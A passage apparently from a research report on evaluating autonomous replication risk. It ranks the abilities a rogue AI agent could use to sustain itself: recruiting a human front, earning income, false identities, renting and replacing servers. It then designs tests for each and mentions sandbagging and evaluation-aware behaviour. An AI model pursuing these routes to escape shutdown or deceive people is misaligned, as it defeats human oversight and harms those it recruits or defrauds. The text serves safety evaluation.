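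| Earning a sustained income | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Passing an identity check with a false identity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Renting cloud computing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Creating and using a wallet | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Signing up for online accounts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Opening a bank account for a willing owner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Forming a company for a willing owner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
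| Making contracts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Recruiting a front scores highest because it can give an agent several other abilities in the table. Someone who agrees to be a front can supply a bank account, a company and a signature. An honest user can lend an agent their own identity, but not a stranger's.

Sustained income ranks equally high because an agent that has it doesn't need a sponsor. Without income, an agent can operate only until the money a user lends it runs out. Income is somewhat easier to detect than a front because it involves customers or victims who may complain.

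Company formation and contracts get most of the publicity but rank low, because an agent can run a company that a person owns and can rent a prepaid server without an enforceable contract. Bank accounts rank low only when they have a willing owner. If the agent invented the owner or persuaded a stranger to be the owner, one of the rows above covers the risk.

### How the ranking changes with the reader's priorities

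Adding the scores treats the four criteria as equally important. A reader who doesn't agree can give each criterion a weight *w* and calculate

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

where *s* is the score for each criterion. The next table gives the totals for the top five when one criterion counts three times as much as each of the others.

| Ability | Equal weights | Substitution × 3 | Delegation × 3 | Detection or reversal × 3 | Measurement × 3 |
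|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting a human front | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Earning a sustained income | 7 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| False identity | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Renting cloud computing | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Wallet | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The other four abilities never reach the top five. Fronts and income come first or joint first in most columns, but someone who cares most about reversal should rank false identity above income and a wallet equal to it. Marino and Juels take a similar position, stressing how hard blockchain transactions are to undo. Someone who wants a result soon should start with income and rank cloud rental above false identity.

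Wallets rank well partly because the scores are added together, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another. A stricter reader could drop any ability that scores zero on a criterion, which would remove wallets and leave the four abilities ranked above them. That seems reasonable here, because a test that every model passes isn't very useful, even if it is cheap.

The scores also depend on the model. If a model can break into well-defended computers, cloud rental might score 0 on substitution and sustained income only 1, lowering their totals to 4 and 6. Recruiting a front stays at 7, since hacking doesn't produce a person who can walk into a bank. A developer whose model is excellent at hacking should worry relatively more about how well it recruits people.

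### Testing whether an agent can recruit a front

Testers could build a mock bank and a mock job site, and pay volunteers to use the site as they would a real one. The volunteers would know they were in a study but not what it was about, and an ethics committee would have to approve this. Each volunteer would get a fictional identity that only the mock bank accepts. The agent would try to persuade a volunteer to open an account and hand over control of it. Testers would record how many volunteers agreed, what the agent paid or promised, and whether it kept control after the bank asked questions. They would also give human recruiters the same task for comparison.

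A small study could be badly misleading. If none of *n* volunteers agrees, the true rate of agreement could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about

3 / n

If testers ask 100 volunteers to act as a front for an agent and all of them refuse, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. An agent that wrote to 10,000 people might then find up to 300 fronts, and it needs only one. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 volunteers, all of whom refused.

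The volunteers also have little to lose because the identities are not their own, and they may agree more readily than people would in real life. But criminals look for people in debt or in a hurry, who may be rare among the volunteers. The test also leaves out developers who act as fronts for their own agents, since those agents don't have to persuade anybody.

### Testing whether an agent can support itself

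Earning income is the easiest of the high-ranked abilities to test with real money, because a consenting company can own the business, customers can receive what they paid for, and a human can stop illegal sales. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both revenue and operating costs. A good test would charge the agent for all its running costs and gradually withdraw the sponsor's support.

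It would also have to last long enough. An agent that starts with a balance *B*, earns *R* a week and spends *C* a week will run out of money after

B / (C − R)

weeks if it spends more than it earns. With $1,000, earnings of $100 and costs of $170, it would survive for about 14 weeks. A month-long trial that looked only at whether the agent was still running would count this slow failure as a success, so testers should publish the weekly profit or loss as well.

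Such a trial would provide little evidence of whether an agent could earn money through crime, which may be easier. Testers could send simulated invoices or scam messages to volunteers, but the volunteers' responses wouldn't show how real victims, banks and police would react. A trial limited to honest work can therefore show that an agent can support itself, but an agent that fails the trial might still support itself through crime.

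Testers should also ask who receives the profit. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose copies each keep their own wallet, share one with the developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect that versions that pay the developer will appear first. Investigators could trace the money from these versions to a human beneficiary, and if the wallet is shared, the developer can also cut off the copies by withdrawing the funds.

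### Testing false identities

A company that sells identity checks could give testers an isolated copy of its product. The agent would apply as a fictional person, and no real bank would open an account. Imitations of real government documents can be illegal to make, even for research, so testers would need legal advice before using them. They could use documents from an invented country, but the company would have to train its software to recognise them, which would make the test less realistic. A government body could help by supplying documents, as the US Department of Homeland Security did for its own tests.

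Testers should publish how often the agent passed, but not the methods it used. They should also compare the agent with a person using the same materials. If both succeed equally often, the result mainly reflects a weak product, and testers learn little about the model from it.

Testing an agent against an isolated product leaves out the bank's other checks and its monitoring of the account. A mock bank could run for several weeks to test whether monitoring detects the agent, but it would need realistic transactions by many other customers. The companies that volunteer their products for testing may also be the ones with the best products, while a real agent would look for the worst.

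### Testing whether an agent can keep a server

A cloud provider could agree to let an agent apply for a server, much as companies let security experts try to break into their systems. The testers would pay the bill, so the provider wouldn't lose money. They would give the agent funds, but no account or person's name to use. They would tell the provider's managers about the test, but not the staff who review new customers.

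The more informative part would come after the agent got in. Testers could shut down its servers without warning and measure how quickly it replaced them. An agent on a single server can't restart itself once that server is off, so it needs at least two. Suppose each server has a one-in-seven chance of being shut down on any day, and a replacement takes two days. After one shutdown, the chance of losing the other server before the replacement is ready is

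1 − (6/7)² ≈ 0.27

The agent would typically lose everything after about four shutdowns. If it could replace a server in two hours, the chance of losing everything in any one shutdown would fall to little more than 1%, and it would survive around 80 shutdowns. The time an agent takes to replace a server is therefore a much better measure of how hard it is to stop than whether it can fill in a sign-up form.

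In any of these tests, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It may do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and treats as another Research Category. It may also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real systems. Testers should therefore run mock services on a closed network and use real providers only with strict limits on what the agent can reach. They also have to work around refusals, as the researchers did in the first ARA tests.

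A provider that agrees to take part in a test is probably more careful than average. To look for careless sellers, researchers can try to buy a server themselves, without an agent, and note what each company asks for.
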